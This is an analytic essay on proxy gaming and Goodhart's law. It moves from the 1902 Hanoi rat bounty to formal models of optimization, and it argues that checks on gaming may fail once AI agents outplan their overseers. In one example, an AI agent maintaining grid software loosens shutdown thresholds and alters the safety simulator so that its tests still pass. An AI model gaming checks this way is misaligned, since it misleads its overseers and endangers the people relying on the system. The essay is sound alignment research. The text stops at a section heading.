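# Proxy gaming and the capability gap between regulator and agent

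## Regulators, agents and proxies

Proxy gaming occurs when one party, the regulator, steers others, the agents, by a measurable proxy for what it wants, and the agents raise the proxy without delivering what the regulator wants. Schools judged by test scores, for example, drill pupils for the test. An AI system trained to earn a high score may find a way to do so that its developers never intended. Economists, biologists and computer scientists have all described this pattern, mostly under different names. Yet many organisms and institutions that depend on proxies still work tolerably well, so something must limit the gaming. One possible explanation is that agents who game a measure are seldom much more capable than the regulator who set it. If so, this limit could fail once people rely on AI systems that plan better than they do.

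A bounty on rats in colonial Hanoi is a simple example of a regulator, agents and a proxy. In 1902 the city's French administrators feared bubonic plague, which was spreading from southern China and which scientists had recently traced to rat fleas. Michael Vann recounts in *Confessions of a Rogue Historian* that they first ordered city workers to kill the rats in the sewers, but the workers refused. The administrators then offered a bounty for every dead rat turned in at city hall. Hundreds of corpses arrived, possibly with infected fleas still on them, and the officials quickly announced that they wanted only the tails.

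For about three months the scheme appeared to succeed. Vann, the historian who came across the episode in the French colonial archives, says in Franceschini's interview *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt* that daily kills rose from a few hundred in April to often between 7,000 and 14,000, with over 20,000 on the peak day. Then in July an official saw a live rat with no tail. Residents were cutting off the tails and releasing the rats to breed. Investigators later found rat farms in the suburban villages and, as Vann told Gilbert (2018) in *Interview with Michael G. Vann*, a black market across Tonkin, in northern Vietnam. The administration abandoned the bounty.

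*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) opens with this case and builds a general theory on it. The paper adds that residents released their now worthless rats when the payments stopped, and that the rat population surged. Vann's essay and the two interviews end with the abandonment of the scheme, so the surge is less well supported than the rest of the story. The theory has four terms. A *regulator* is anything that pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting others based on a measurement; in Hanoi it was the colonial government. The *goal* is the outcome the regulator pursues, in this case fewer rats. The *agents* are whatever the regulator rewards or selects, which in Hanoi were the people bringing in tails. The *proxy* is the output or trait of the agents that the regulator uses to stand for the goal.

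Neither the regulator nor the agent needs a mind. A peahen that picks a mate by his plumage is a regulator, although she presumably has no thought of her offspring's fitness, and a video on a social media platform is an agent even though it does nothing. There only need to be several ways of producing the proxy, and feedback from the regulator that favours some of them over others. *Gaming* therefore means raising the proxy in ways that do not serve the goal, with or without intent. The cases below all come from John and colleagues.

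| Case | Regulator | Agents | Goal | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 1902 | Colonial government | Residents | Fewer rats | Rat tails |
| Schooling | Government, funders | Teachers, schools | Knowledge and skills | Test scores |
| Vietnam War | Government, military leaders | Soldiers | Victory | Body count |
| Social media | Platform company | Videos and other content | Entertainment | Clicks, time on the platform |
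| Mate choice | Peahens | Peacocks | Fit offspring | Plumage |

*Proxy failure* is the divergence of a proxy from its goal that results from optimizing the proxy. John and colleagues model the phrase on "market failure" and intend it to cover partial divergence as well as total breakdown. Whether something counts as a proxy failure depends on the regulator and its goal, so one has to name both first. For example, the artificial sweetener aspartame activates the tongue's sweetness receptors about 200 times as strongly as sugar but supplies almost no energy. This is a failure relative to the receptors' evolutionary function, which is to find energy-rich food, but not relative to the goal of a person who chose a diet drink to get sweetness with few calories.

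The phenomenon is best known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. Its popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Related ideas include Campbell's law, which concerns test scores in education, and the McNamara fallacy, which concerns body counts in Vietnam. The sociologist Robert Merton had already described bureaucrats who put the rule in place of its purpose in 1940. The popular wording of Goodhart's law is too strong. Many measures remain fairly good after they become targets, and a theory of proxy failure has to explain those cases as well as the disasters.

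### Why regulators use proxies

John and colleagues argue that regulators can seldom prevent proxy gaming by rewarding the goal itself instead of a proxy, because they are limited in what they can observe, what they can foresee and how they can choose.

The limit on observation is called *legibility*, a term from the anthropologist James C. Scott. The Hanoi authorities could not run a continuous census of rats. Even with a perfect census, they could not have used it to pay individuals, because a fall in the total does not reveal who caused it, and everyone would have had reason to leave the catching to others. With tails, they could pay whoever brought them in. Regulators are also limited in what they can predict. A perfect proxy for a complex goal would require a model of everything an agent might do and all the consequences, which no finite regulator has. The Hanoi authorities, for example,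 seem not to have foreseen that people would farm rats.

The limit on choice is more abstract. A regulator that wants to choose consistently, so that preferring A to B and B to C commits it to preferring A to C, has to rank its options, which amounts to scoring them on a single scale, however much information it starts with. This argument is weaker than the other two. It explains why proxies tend to be single numbers, but a single number could in principle track the goal exactly. The argument does hold for goals that cannot be put on one scale at all, and John and colleagues concede that some goals are like this. Most of the error has to come from what the regulator cannot see or foresee. Agents face the same limits, which matters for any comparison between the two sides. A resident of Hanoi could not foresee everything either, but had much less to foresee than the regulator did.

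### Pressure and failure

An imperfect proxy does no harm while nobody acts on it. John and colleagues name two conditions that together create a pressure towards failure. First, the feedback must have consequences for the agents, through payment, promotion, survival or mating, and higher stakes increase the pressure. Second, the system must be complex, meaning that many causal routes lead to the proxy and some of them bypass the goal.

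Hanoi's rat bounty has an example of each kind of route. Killing a sewer rat and cutting off its tail raised the proxy and served the goal. Blocking the drains would have served the goal but earned nothing. Cutting off a tail and releasing the rat earned the bounty without reducing the rat population, and farming rats earned the bounty while working against the goal. The government paid the same for a tail however it was obtained, so residents had an incentive to choose the easiest method. The switch from corpses to tails made this worse, because a tail, unlike a corpse, doesn't prove that a rat has died.

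The most efficient way to raise a proxy often serves the goal badly, partly because there are many ways to raise it. The more there are, the less likely it is that the most efficient one also serves the goal best. The regulator also chose the proxy with a limited set of circumstances in mind, and optimization pushes the system outside them. There were presumably no rat farms around Hanoi before there was a bounty on tails, so a count of tails would once have been a fair guide to the number of dead rats. Even random mutation with selection will eventually find the efficient ways to raise a proxy, so the search need not be clever. John and colleagues admit that the link between complexity and failure "remains to be rigorously tested", and they offer no formal model of the general mechanism.

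Pressure towards failure is not failure, and the distinction carries most of the weight in what follows. John and colleagues list several ways in which a proxy can be under pressure and still hold:

- The proxy may have a direct causal tie to the goal, like the "index signals" of biology, which an animal cannot fake.
- Agents may inflate the proxy while it stays informative, because the better ones still produce more of it.
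- The regulator may tolerate some noise.
- Something may select among regulators, so that those with bad proxies do not last.

*Containment* means that proxy failure, for whatever reason, stays small enough that the regulator still gets much of what it wants. It comes in degrees. Unlike the Hanoi bounty, an exam that rewards some cramming but still separates competent candidates from incompetent ones is a contained case.

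The theory risks being circular. If the pressure is always present and proxies fail whenever nothing counterbalances it, any outcome can be explained afterwards by saying that a constraint was present or missing. The theory is informative only where it identifies the constraints in advance. The boldest such claim in John and colleagues is that selection on the regulator limits divergence, and that failure can be persistent and far-reaching where regulators face little selection, as in some human institutions. It is disputed whether this explains containment better than a rough parity of ability between agents and regulators does.

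### The treadmill and the cascade

A regulator that notices gaming can respond, and the agents can respond in turn. The biologists Dakota McCoy and David Haig named this the *proxy treadmill* in a 2020 paper on conflict between mothers and embryos, where the proxy is a hormone signal in early pregnancy. John and colleagues extend the idea to other systems and describe three symptoms. The system is unstable, since agents never stop searching for ways to game the proxy. The proxy escalates as agents find ways to make more of it and regulators demand more, as with school grades or publication counts. The proxy also grows more elaborate, as when universities consider extracurricular activities as well as grades because grades no longer tell applicants apart. A regulator may be unable to leave the treadmill on its own. Princeton University tried to halt grade inflation, but no other university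 followed, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it dropped the policy. A treadmill can waste a great deal of effort and still count as containment, provided the regulator keeps up. The officials in Hanoi did not keep up; they learned of the farms after about three months and had no better proxy to offer.

The *proxy cascade* limits proxy drift from above. Most regulators are agents of some larger regulator, and the proxy at one level becomes the goal at the next level down. Suppose a company's managers want profit and judge the sales department by its revenue. The department then wants revenue, and judges its salespeople by the number of telephone calls they make. The salespeople keep their calls short to fit more in, and lose sales that a longer conversation would have won. Revenue falls, which gives the head of sales a reason to find out why. The department could also cheat by booking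 revenue that does not exist, but profit would then suffer and the managers would have a reason to investigate. If nobody investigates, the company may go bankrupt. Market selection thus limits how far any proxy inside the firm can drift from its goal, even though no one in the market knows how the firm counts its calls.

The cascade is probably the article's most important mechanism for containment, but it has two weaknesses. First, it protects only the goal at the top. A company whose proxies work well may still make its profit by polluting a river, and John and colleagues acknowledge that profit can diverge from social welfare. Second, it takes time. They note that gaming may be visible inside companies only because the market has not yet had time to punish a new form of it. An agent that invents new forms faster than the level above can react would escape the cascade for as long as it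 stayed ahead.

### Measuring optimization power

How far a proxy drifts depends partly on how hard something is searching for ways to raise it, and a common unit for that would be useful. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposes one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, starts from a ranking of the possible outcomes and a way of measuring the space they occupy, which for a finite list can be a simple count. Take the outcome that the searcher achieved, find the share of all outcomes that rank at least as high, and convert the share to bits:

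$$\text{optimization power} = -\log_2\left(\frac{\text{outcomes ranked at least as high as the one achieved}}{\text{all possible outcomes}}\right)$$

If a teacher finds the one lesson plan out of 1,024 that yields the highest test scores, the teacher has exerted 10 bits of optimization power, because 1,024 is 2^10. Choosing plans at random would take 1,024 attempts on average to do as well. Each further bit halves the share of plans that score as well, so 20 bits means finding roughly the best plan in a million.

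The figure depends on the ranking, so it is useful for describing proxy failure. If a plan ranks first for test scores but half of all plans are at least as good for what pupils learn, choosing it scores 10 bits on the proxy and 1 bit on the goal.

It depends just as much on the baseline. Adding another 1,024 useless plans to the list raises the teacher's choice to 11 bits, although the teacher has done nothing new. As commenters on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out, the space of possibilities in real problems often has no clear boundary, and then there is no natural total to divide by.

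The formula does not include the resources a search uses. A searcher that stumbles on the best plan after a thousand tries and one that works it out in a single step both score 10 bits. Someone in the discussion under *How to measure optimisation power* replied that resources such as computing time and memory already count implicitly. That may be true of a whole system working to a deadline, where waste leads to a worse result, but it does not distinguish between two searchers that reach the same result. Dividing the score by time does not solve the problem either. Under MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power*, one reader suggested bits per second but immediately noted that the score would then rise with clock speed, and a desk calculator does not become intelligent when it runs a billion times faster.

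Bits also don't match people's sense of difficulty. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post compared two tasks, each with an output of ten million binary digits. In the first, all the digits must be the same. Only two strings qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits, even though a few lines of code can do it. In the second, the digits must form a pleasant song when played as a sound file. Vastly more strings qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, but the task is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task really would be harder for a searcher trying strings at random, and that capturing what humans find impressive requires a more complicated measure built on this one.

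Another commenter imagined a fool who knows the password to a huge abandoned bank account. The fool can bring about outcomes that Einstein could not, and so has more optimization power without being any cleverer. Counting this kind of advantage as optimization power may not be a serious flaw when the subject is proxy gaming. The residents of Hanoi did not need to be more intelligent than the French officials, because they knew the villages and handled the rats, while the officials saw only a count of tails.

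## Whether checks on gaming work because agents are not much more capable

If gaming stays within bounds because agents are seldom much more capable than their regulators, those bounds may not hold for advanced AI. Capability here covers information, speed, breadth of search and foresight. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Gaming is common, but it often stays within bounds.
2. It stays within bounds because regulators answer new forms of gaming about as fast as agents find them.
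3. Regulators can keep this up only while agents are not much more capable than they are.
4. Advanced AI systems will plan better than the people and procedures that oversee them.
5. So the usual bounds on gaming will give way for those systems.

In drug regulation, gaming stayed within bounds, and the regulators' responses plausibly helped. John and colleagues cite the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, who describe how pharmaceutical companies and regulators countered each other's moves through the twentieth century. The companies often got around the rules, but medicines still became far safer than when people sold arsenic as a universal cure.

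An institution's survival alone is weaker evidence. In a commentary on the article by John and colleagues in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, the social psychologist José-Miguel Fernández-Dols argues that a society can keep up an "illusion of accomplishment" for centuries. His main example is religion. Devout mafiosi observe the rites without becoming holy, yet the churches that prescribe those rites have lasted for thousands of years. An institution may therefore survive because gaming did little damage, or because nobody measured the damage. Anyone who claims that a proxy has withstood gaming needs a measure of the goal that is independent of the proxy.

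Premise 3, about relative capability, is close to true by definition. If capability includes the speed at which each side finds and answers new tricks, an agent with a large enough lead will find them faster than the regulator can answer them. The premise isn't quite a truism, because people can often check work they couldn't have done themselves, and the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Paul Christiano disagree about how much a principal loses by knowing less than its agent. Still, the argument depends mostly on premise 2, the claim that regulators contain gaming by answering it. If something else contains gaming, an agent could become far more capable without that check failing. Premise 2 may also be true of only some systems, in which case the conclusion would hold only for AI systems whose overseers rely on answering each new trick as it appears.

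### Agents who already have the advantage

The closest published statement of this argument is another commentary, by the management scholar Moldoveanu. He argues that when the agent and regulator want different things, and each can model and manipulate the other, their relative sophistication strongly affects how a proxy fails.

His simplest example is a salesperson whose quarterly commission is 10% on the first $1 million of sales, 15% on the second million and 20% on anything above that. She expects to sell $4 million in a year. If she spreads the sales evenly over four quarters, she earns $400,000. If she closes them all in one quarter, she earns $650,000, so her employer pays $250,000 more for the same sales and gets more erratic revenue. A flat rate would stop this. The fix is easy because the salesperson is only a little ahead of her employer here. But she can look for other ways to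 game the system, such as getting more revenue counted towards her bonus than the company records, or disparaging her colleagues to their clients so that the clients come to her.

Moldoveanu divides the agent's advantage into informational and computational sophistication. An agent with more informational sophistication sees more, draws finer distinctions and remembers more reliably. He illustrates it with an expert forecaster whose pay depends on the probability she gave to whatever event then happened:

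$$\text{pay} = A + B\log p(e_i)$$

Here A is a fixed wage, B is a positive constant that sets the stakes, and p(e_i) is the probability she gave to the event e_i that occurred. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the second term is a fine that grows as that probability shrinks. The forecaster expects to earn most if she reports her true beliefs, but she may still be able to game the scheme because she draws up the list of events. Her employer doesn't know which events are worth distinguishing, which is partly why it hired her.

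Suppose A is $100,000 and B is $10,000, with natural logarithms. If she divides next year's market into four equally likely outcomes, she loses about $13,900 whichever of them occurs. If she instead makes the honest but almost useless forecast that demand will change, and is rightly 99% sure of it, she expects to lose about $560.

An agent with more computational sophistication thinks faster, sees further ahead and takes more actions. In Moldoveanu's example, the chairperson of a board wants to remove the chief executive for poor performance or fraud, and has to win over the directors one by one. The chief executive works out who influences whom, persuades the crucial directors that the chairperson is biased or mistaken, and gathers enough support to remove the chairperson first. This requires thinking one move further ahead and making the necessary calls in time, which are the abilities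 the board hired the chief executive for.

Moldoveanu thinks the same is true of agents generally. Regulators employ agents because the agents are better than they are at something, and that advantage will almost always let agents satisfy the regulator's measure while gaming it. Regulators can hire former agents who know the tricks, as private equity firms do, or bring in outside experts, or offer agents a stake large enough to make them owners. He considers none of these safe against a wily agent. In his view, the system ultimately relies on agents wanting to become principals one day.

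This supports a link between capability and gaming, but it counts against the claim that rough parity keeps gaming within bounds. If agents are usually more capable and most companies still function, then either regulators don't need to answer gaming as fast as it arises, or they can do so while less capable. A defender of the argument could reply that it is compatible with a moderate lead for agents and rules out only a large one. That is reasonable, but the capability gap must then be measured across the whole contest, not only in the agent's speciality. The salesperson knows her customers better than her employer does, but the employer has accountants, lawyers and the power to dismiss her. The chief executive is more dangerous, because speed and persuasion also decide who keeps the power of dismissal.

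In *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity*, Braganza, John and colleagues (2024) reply to the commentaries on their article. They find it plausible that agents are often more capable than regulators at the task in hand, and think the idea is worth pursuing, particularly in economics. But they object that proxies also fail when agents are passive, and think passive selection describes many social cases better than devious planning does.

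The objection is correct, but it does little to weaken the argument about AI, which concerns what limits gaming. A passive agent may still be the product of a powerful search. An embryo does not plan, for example, but natural selection has acted on an enormous number of its variants. A fair comparison with the regulator should therefore include whatever process improves the agent. For an AI system, that process is training, which can find ways to raise a score before the system can plan anything.

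Braganza and colleagues also point out that sophisticated agents can agree to limit their gaming. They borrow an argument about wasteful competition from the economist Robert Frank. Some newborn marsupials have evolved oversized forelimbs because they have to race one another to their mother's teats, which are too few to go round. If they could all agree to halve the size of their forelimbs, the same ones would win and all would save energy. Athletes, unlike marsupials, can make such agreements, and their organisations ban doping. Greater sophistication can therefore reduce proxy failure as well as increase it.

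The doping ban is a special case, however, because doping harms the athletes themselves and gives nobody much of an advantage if all of them do it. Agents have no such reason to give up gaming that harms only the regulator, and they may even cooperate in it. Another commentator, Milind Watve, observes that academic journals and their authors both gain from inflating a journal's citation figures. Even when agents agree on a ban, somebody has to enforce it, and doping remains considerably more common than positive tests. More capable agents would be better at making agreements, but they could as easily agree to work against the regulator as to compete fairly.

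The reply also disputes Moldoveanu's hope that ambition keeps agents honest. An agent who wants to become a regulator has to win first, so they should concentrate on gaming the system while young. This seems right wherever promotion depends on the proxy.

### Rival explanations and what they predict

John and colleagues explain containment mainly by selection acting on the regulator, and never by parity of ability. They and their commentators also mention other mechanisms. These explanations are hard to tell apart while agents and regulators are roughly matched, but their predictions differ once the agent is far more capable.

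| What keeps gaming within bounds | What to expect from a far more capable agent |
|---|---|
| Regulators answer gaming as fast as it appears | Containment fails |
| Selection removes regulators with bad proxies | Single regulators fail sooner, but containment survives across the population if better regulators exist |
| The proxy has a causal tie to the goal | Containment holds until the agent finds a way round the tie |
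| Regulators use many changing proxies | Containment weakens as the agent learns to predict the proxies or satisfy them all |
| Agents share the regulator's purpose | Containment holds, and may improve |

According to John and colleagues, selection removes regulators with bad proxies and, over time, favours proxies that are harder to game. They illustrate what happens without selection with an apocryphal story about a Soviet factory. Planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it made, and it produced millions of flimsy ones. When they switched to rewarding weight, it made one immense nail. In a market, customers would have refused to buy either kind of nail. Nothing in the story implies that the factory's managers were cleverer than the planners, and the planners did respond to the gaming, so a response from a roughly equal regulator was not enough to stop it. But it is only a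 story, and the managers' better knowledge of their factory could also explain the outcome.

Selection among regulators does not require anyone to understand the gaming, so in principle it can work against agents of any ability. David Haig, the biologist who helped to name the proxy treadmill, adds in a commentary that nobody can read the criteria of markets or natural selection in advance, so they are hard to prepare for. But selection needs a supply of regulators to choose from. If a very capable agent ruins one company, a competitor with better proxies can take its place. If the same agent works for every company, or if no available proxy holds up against it, there is no better company to take over. Selection also cannot protect a regulator that has no competitors, and humanity as a whole would be such a regulator.

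Selection and parity may both be part of the explanation. Perhaps regulators survive because they respond to gaming quickly. Selection would then explain why good regulators exist, and their speed would explain how they contain gaming. Neither mechanism would work against an agent that could game faster than any regulator could respond.

A causal tie between proxy and goal protects the regulator however clever the agent is, as long as the tie holds. Keith Harris, an evolutionary ecologist, notes in his commentary that such a tie can mean either that an animal cannot change the level of its signal or that it can raise the signal only at a large sacrifice that never shrinks. A signal that relies on sacrifice is probably more exposed to a capable agent, because a wider search is likely to turn up ways of producing it with less sacrifice. The proxy may also be tied to something short of the goal.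 For example, paying for corpses instead of tails would not have stopped the rat farms. If this explanation is right, a proxy could hold through a large rise in the agent's ability and then fail suddenly when an agent finds a way around it.

Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, recommend using many proxies that change over time and having agents spend periods apart from one another. They point to the brain, where separate circuits drive eating, drinking and mating. Each drive is a rough proxy for evolutionary fitness, and together they track fitness better than any single drive pursued to excess. Addiction occurs when the system gets stuck on a single goal.

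They make a similar case for diversity among agents. If programs evolve by playing rock-paper-scissors against each other and all of them always play rock, a mutant that always plays paper will take over. The population can keep cycling like this without ever improving. A diverse population forces the programs to find new solutions, and researchers have observed the same effect in much more complex games. Human groups also solve problems better when members first work alone and then combine their solutions.

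Braganza and colleagues agree that diversity helps, but they point out that consistent choice still reduces to a single score, which agents can game however many proxies go into it. Diversity therefore makes failure slower or less likely but doesn't rule it out. They see more promise in giving up consistency, so that proxies can conflict, and in changing the proxies at the right pace. Each proxy should stay in force long enough for agents to improve on it but be replaced before they can hack it.

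An agent's capability affects whether a regulator can change its proxy slowly enough to allow honest improvements but quickly enough to prevent hacks. Suppose agents need three months to make an honest improvement and twelve months to find a hack. A regulator that changes its proxy every six months gets the improvement and avoids the hack. Now suppose a more capable agent makes the honest improvement in two months and finds the hack in one. No schedule will work against this agent, mainly because its hacking has sped up more than its honest work.

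Keeping the criteria secret also has little effect on an agent that can predict them. Haig suggests that people may strive harder for excellence when they do not know how a judge will assess their work, although secrecy also makes it easier for the judge to be corrupt.

Kurth-Nelson and colleagues extend their view to AI, warning against concentrating intelligence in one place and calling for a variety of AI systems with different objectives and ways of working. Running many copies of one model would presumably not provide this variety, since a hack that one copy finds would work for all.

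The last explanation is that many agents do not want to game the proxy. Tomer Ullman and Sophie Bridgers, two cognitive scientists who also wrote a commentary on John and colleagues, argue that gaming often has little to do with a faulty measure. Suppose a parent tells a child who is watching videos on a tablet to put it down, and the child lays it on the table and keeps watching. The child understood what the parent wanted. People usually infer the purpose behind a request without noticing, and most would understand that someone asking for rat tails wants to get rid of rats. Adding caveats does not stop someone who is determined to misunderstand, because every caveat offers another loophole. Appealing to common ground, as in "you know what I mean", can work better.

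If willingness is what matters, greater capability should do no harm and may help, since a more capable agent will better understand what the regulator wants. Ullman and Bridgers add that an appeal to common ground does not work with a machine that merely optimizes a given function. This limit applies less to current language models, which infer what people mean, but they can understand a purpose without adopting it.

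Fernández-Dols reports an experiment that suggests willingness matters. Participants could misreport the result of a coin flip to earn money they did not deserve. They did so when they saw the experimenter's instructions as an arbitrary imposition, but not when the instructions were clear and procedurally fair. Cheating was presumably no harder in the fair version, so a difference in ability is unlikely to explain the result. But this was a psychology experiment, and a sense of fairness may restrain people less when their career depends on the proxy. Proxies can also reduce willingness. Braganza and colleagues note that judging doctors or scientists by metrics implies that they do not care about doing good work, which can demotivate them.

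Burns, another commentator, argues that a proxy is often an attempt to impose the regulator's goals on the agent, and that it is likely to fail if the goals are hard to align and the agent is able to resist. Capability would then matter a great deal if the agent's goals conflict with the regulator's, but very little if the agent shares the regulator's purpose. An experiment on agents with conflicting goals therefore could not show that capable agents in general escape control.

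### A threshold or a gradual decline

The argument in premises leaves open how containment would end. It might hold up well until the capability gap reaches some critical size and then collapse, or the regulator might lose a little more of what it wants with every increase in the gap. A gradual decline would give some warning, but if there is a threshold, a good record with moderately capable agents is poor evidence about very capable ones.

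A race between gaming and repair can produce either pattern, depending on what limits the regulator. Suppose the regulator can close at most ten loopholes a month on average, one at a time, and that discoveries and repairs both come at random times. If agents find five loopholes a month, the average number open is one, by a standard result from queueing theory. If they find nine, the average is nine. If they find eleven, an increase of less than a quarter, the regulator can no longer keep up, and the backlog grows by about one loophole a month without limit.

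Suppose instead that the regulator can work on any number of loopholes at once, but always needs three months to close one. If agents find two a month, about six are open at any time. If they find twenty, about sixty are open. The damage increases in proportion to how fast agents find loopholes, with no threshold beyond which it grows out of control. Real regulators probably face limits on both how many loopholes they can work on at once and how fast they can close each one. The example treats all loopholes as equally harmful, but a more capable agent may find worse ones.

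Harris's commentary describes the same contrast in biology. He compares how fast observers, such as peahens, change their preferences with how fast signallers raise their signals and how fast the cost of signalling falls. Observers that adapt much faster than signallers can learn to ignore inflated signals. As observers become relatively slower, inflated signals last longer, so the loss is gradual. The change is closer to a threshold when the cost of signalling starts to fall faster than signallers increase their investment, because cost then no longer limits the signal. Harris presents this as a framework and has not yet built the full model.

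In this framework, the proxy treadmill slows when observers are slow, because nobody is replacing the inflated signals. A period without new countermeasures may therefore mean that the regulator has fallen behind, not that the agents have stopped gaming.

To tell a threshold from a gradual decline, an experimenter would have to vary the capability gap in many small steps, keep the stakes and the agents' goals the same, and measure the true goal independently of the proxy. Comparing one weak agent with one strong agent would not be enough, since the strong agent would do more damage under either pattern. The experimenter would also have to choose the capability scale beforehand, because how steep a decline looks can depend on the measure of ability used. Scoring each trial only as a success or a failure can also make a steady decline look like a collapse.

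A more informative test would hold the gap constant and track losses over time. If limited capacity creates a threshold, losses should level off at any gap below it and keep growing at any gap above it. If the decline is gradual, losses should level off at every gap, but at a higher level for larger gaps. The test needs a regulator that responds to what the agents do. Experiments in which an agent optimizes against a fixed proxy can measure the damage from gaming when the regulator doesn't respond, but not how large a gap a responsive regulator can withstand.

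## Mathematical models of optimization and regulation

In the simplest formal models of proxy gaming, an agent maximizes a fixed proxy and no regulator responds. These models show how much damage an agent of unlimited ability would do if nobody tried to stop it. The damage ranges from none to ruin.

### A proxy that never changes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of features that the regulator values. More of any feature is better, but resources are scarce, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. Each feature has a lowest possible value. The regulator's goal, or *true utility*, depends on all the features, but the proxy depends on only some of them, because the regulator cannot list or measure the rest. The agent changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

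Their first theorem is that if this process converges, every feature the proxy omits ends at its floor. Suppose an omitted feature were still above its floor. The agent could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy and use the freed resources to raise a feature that the proxy counts. The proxy would rise, so the process could not have converged. The agent need not be hostile to the omitted features, because it lowers them only to free resources.

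Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four numbers cannot add up to more than 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. If revenue and engagement rise together at the expense of the others, the total climbs to 20, with all four at 5, then falls to about 14.1, with revenue and engagement at 7.07 and the other two at zero. Anyone who saw only the rise would have thought the proxy a good one. In their own simulation, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that true utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever two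 features they put in the proxy.

Their second theorem gives the conditions under which optimization ends below any given level of utility. The main condition is that, for every level of utility, the states that are feasible with the available resources and at least that good form a compact (closed and bounded) region. Going far enough in any direction then leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than the chosen level. In addition, at least one omitted feature must have a sufficiently low lower bound.

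The requirement about floors matters more than it may seem to. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical study of this model, has an example with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is x + y, neither feature can fall below zero, and resources limit the two as follows:

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

True utility is x + y, which peaks at about 6.64 when both features are about 3.32. But beauty, y, is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. Fully optimizing the proxy drives y to zero and x to about 4.25, so true utility is also about 4.25. That is a loss if the world starts at (3, 3), where true utility is 6, and a gain if it starts at (2, 2), where true utility is 4. The agent, the proxy and the amount of optimization are the same in both cases, and compactness holds in both.

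The result depends on the lower bound on beauty. If beauty could fall to −10, the agent would push it there, because the proxy doesn't include beauty. The agent would give up ten units of beauty to raise happiness only from 4.25 to 4.32, and true utility would be about −5.7.

A floor under an unmeasured feature can therefore limit the harm from even an unlimited optimizer, without any response from the regulator. How much protection this gives depends on how bad things are at the floor and whether the floor holds, as it always does in the model. Some real floors are guaranteed by nature or arithmetic, since a platform cannot show fewer than zero kinds of content. Others, such as a minimum safety standard, hold only while somebody enforces them, and a capable agent may find a way to evade them.

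Neth also objects that compactness excludes too much, because it rules out any utility function with a lower bound. Suppose we convert x + y into a score between 0 and 1 using an S-shaped curve that preserves the ranking of states. The agent behaves as before, and the proxy fails in the same way. But every feasible state now scores above zero, even one with beauty at minus a million, so the feasible states that score at least zero form an unbounded region and compactness fails.

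Neth proposes two conditions to replace it:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible state that maximizes true utility, some omitted feature is above its floor. Full optimization of the proxy then misses the best state.
- *Actual Balance*: some omitted feature is above its floor at the start, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its floor is worse than the start. Full optimization then leaves the regulator worse off than doing nothing.

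In the example, Minimal Balance holds wherever the world starts, and the regulator ends up about 2.4 short of the best possible total. Actual Balance holds only when the starting total is above about 4.25, so it holds at (3, 3) but not at (2, 2).

The Actual Balance condition comes close to assuming its conclusion. The first theorem already shows that every omitted feature ends at its minimum, and the condition adds only that such states are worse than the start. It is still useful because a regulator can apply it by comparing the present state with one in which something unmeasured is at its minimum. Neth finds the condition plausible because the world is already somewhat well-rounded. A regulator that already does well on things it does not measure has more to lose from a narrow proxy than one that does badly on everything. These results concern only where optimization ends, not how quickly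 it gets there, and Neth acknowledges that the model contains no strategic interaction.

### How much a safe proxy would have to contain

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate how detailed a proxy would have to be for a regulator to avoid proxy gaming. They consider proxies that score outcomes rather than the actions that lead to them. In one of their examples, an AI agent maintains the software of an electricity grid and is scored on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, and it alters the simulator so that the software still passes. These changes make a blackout much more likely. An agent that acted at random would be harmless by comparison, because it would be very unlikely to write a code change that anyone would accept.

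Marklund and colleagues use such ignorant behaviour as their baseline and call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold that is no higher than this baseline. They then prove a lower limit on the information about the goal that a proxy must carry to avoid catastrophe. In the simplest version, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and the limit is

$$\text{bits} \ge \frac{1}{p}\left(v\log_2\frac{v}{q} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-q}\right)$$

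Here q is the share of outcomes that are safe, v is the required chance of a safe result, and p is the chance that any given outcome is within the agent's reach. The factor 1/p appears because the agent probably can't reach any one safe outcome that the proxy singles out, so the proxy must also rank a long list of alternatives.

If 1% of outcomes are safe, one outcome in a million is attainable, and the regulator wants a safe result at least half the time, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, which is very little. The requirement becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are vastly rarer than 1%, as Marklund and colleagues think they are. They suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the proxy might need millions or billions of such outcomes.

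This estimate is much less secure than the theorem. The theorem assumes that each outcome's value is independent of the others, so knowing that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about a slightly different blackout. Marklund and colleagues also consider a version where similar outcomes form clusters of equal value, and they argue that the number of alternatives could remain just as large. But people's preferences have more structure than either version allows, and a learned proxy can use that structure.

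They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. For any limit on how much information a proxy can carry, some proxy within that limit beats the baseline if the agent optimizes it gently enough. The proof requires that the best ignorant policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out. True utility can therefore rise with capability before it falls, a pattern that experiments on reward models have also found. The theorem does not locate the peak or cover a regulator that repairs the proxy along the way. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually patch a failure once they know of it, and say the difficulty is the number of failures nobody has yet thought of.

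### Changing the proxy along the way

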